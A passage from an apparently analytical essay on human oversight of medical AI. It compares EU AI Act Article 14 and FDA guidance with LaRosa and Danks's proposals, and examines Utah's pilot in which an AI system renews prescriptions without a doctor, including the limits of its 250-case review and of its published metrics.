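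None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, so it should apply to most medical devices.

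Article 14 is broader than the FDA's condition because it covers systems that a doctor has no time to question. It also calls for users to understand both what a system can do and its limitations, which could reduce under-reliance as well as over-reliance. However, it names only over-reliance as a danger. The trained doctors in Pakistan also showed that people can be aware of a bias without being able to resist it.

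Regulators may also find it hard to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess human oversight. An inspector can confirm that an override button exists and that a manual mentions automation bias. To find out whether radiologists use the button at the right times, she would need to test them on cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong, and count how often they accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. Article 14 requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately before anyone acts on them, but it has no such rule for diagnoses.

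### How much of LaRosa and Danks's programme exists?

LaRosa and Danks wanted training for doctors under independent oversight, educated consent from patients, and a human alternative until AI becomes the standard of care. The two texts adopt very little of this.

| Proposed rule | FDA guidance | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Training that an outside body oversees and approves | Not adopted; one example assumes that the user has enough training | In part; overseers must be able to understand the system, but no outside body approves their training |
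| Educated consent | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| A human alternative for the patient | Not adopted | Not adopted; the overseer may disregard the system, but the patient gets no right to refuse it |

The gaps partly reflect different aims. LaRosa and Danks wanted to protect patients' trust in doctors, while the FDA and the EU are mainly concerned with what the software does and whether a professional can control it. Other laws may still give patients a right to information or to refuse treatment. The lack of an outside check on training is probably the most serious gap for clinicians' own trust, because the maker or the hospital can decide for itself what counts as understanding the system.

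### Prescriptions without a doctor

All these remedies assume that a clinician sees the advice before anything happens to the patient, but that is not always true in a pilot that Utah began in December 2025. In the pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, patients confirm that they are in Utah, and the system reviews their prescription history and asks them clinical questions. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to a pharmacy. The system covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injections.

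Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The system then renews prescriptions in that class on its own and refers only uncertain cases to a doctor. This resembles the staged introduction that LaRosa and Danks recommended for autonomous systems, but drug regulators would normally expect larger trials with a comparison group. If the doctors found no mistakes in 250 prescriptions, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%, which would still allow up to about 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. If a class includes a drug that few people take, the 250 prescriptions may also contain hardly any for that drug.

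Doctronic reported that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company reviewed those cases itself, and the figure measures agreement with doctors, not whether patients did well. Planning urgent care treatment is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug he has taken for years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, gives the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. A doctor would consider whether the drug caused it. A program can ask about side effects, but the patient may not think the rash worth reporting.

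Once the clinician has left the process, three things take the place of her trust. The first is the state's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The second is malpractice insurance, which holds the system to the same standard as a doctor but compensates patients for harm rather than preventing it. The third is the system's own judgement of when it is uncertain, which is the hardest to verify because a case in which the system is confident and wrong never reaches a doctor.

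The pharmacist may now be the first professional to see the prescription. She can catch a dangerous drug combination if her records show it, but she did not hear the patient's answers. She has to decide how much to trust a prescriber that is new to her, with little information about it except the state's approval.

The American Medical Association warned that AI prescribing without a doctor's input poses serious risks, and by July 2026 Utah's medical board wanted the state's pilot halted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's Department of Commerce, thinks it is up to the company to build trust with its patients. In NDTV Profit's *Artificial Intelligence Begins Renewing Prescriptions Without Doctors In Utah*, she adds that she wants people to trust that the state is watching carefully. At least until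 there are results, they would be trusting the regulator's role.

Utah has promised to publish data from its pilot of AI prescription renewals, including safety outcomes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history*. The pilot will track access to refills, delays, patient satisfaction and avoidable emergency visits. Access and satisfaction could look excellent even if the system renewed drugs that a doctor would have stopped. To detect that, doctors would have to keep reviewing a random sample of renewals after the first 250, including those the system did not flag as uncertain.
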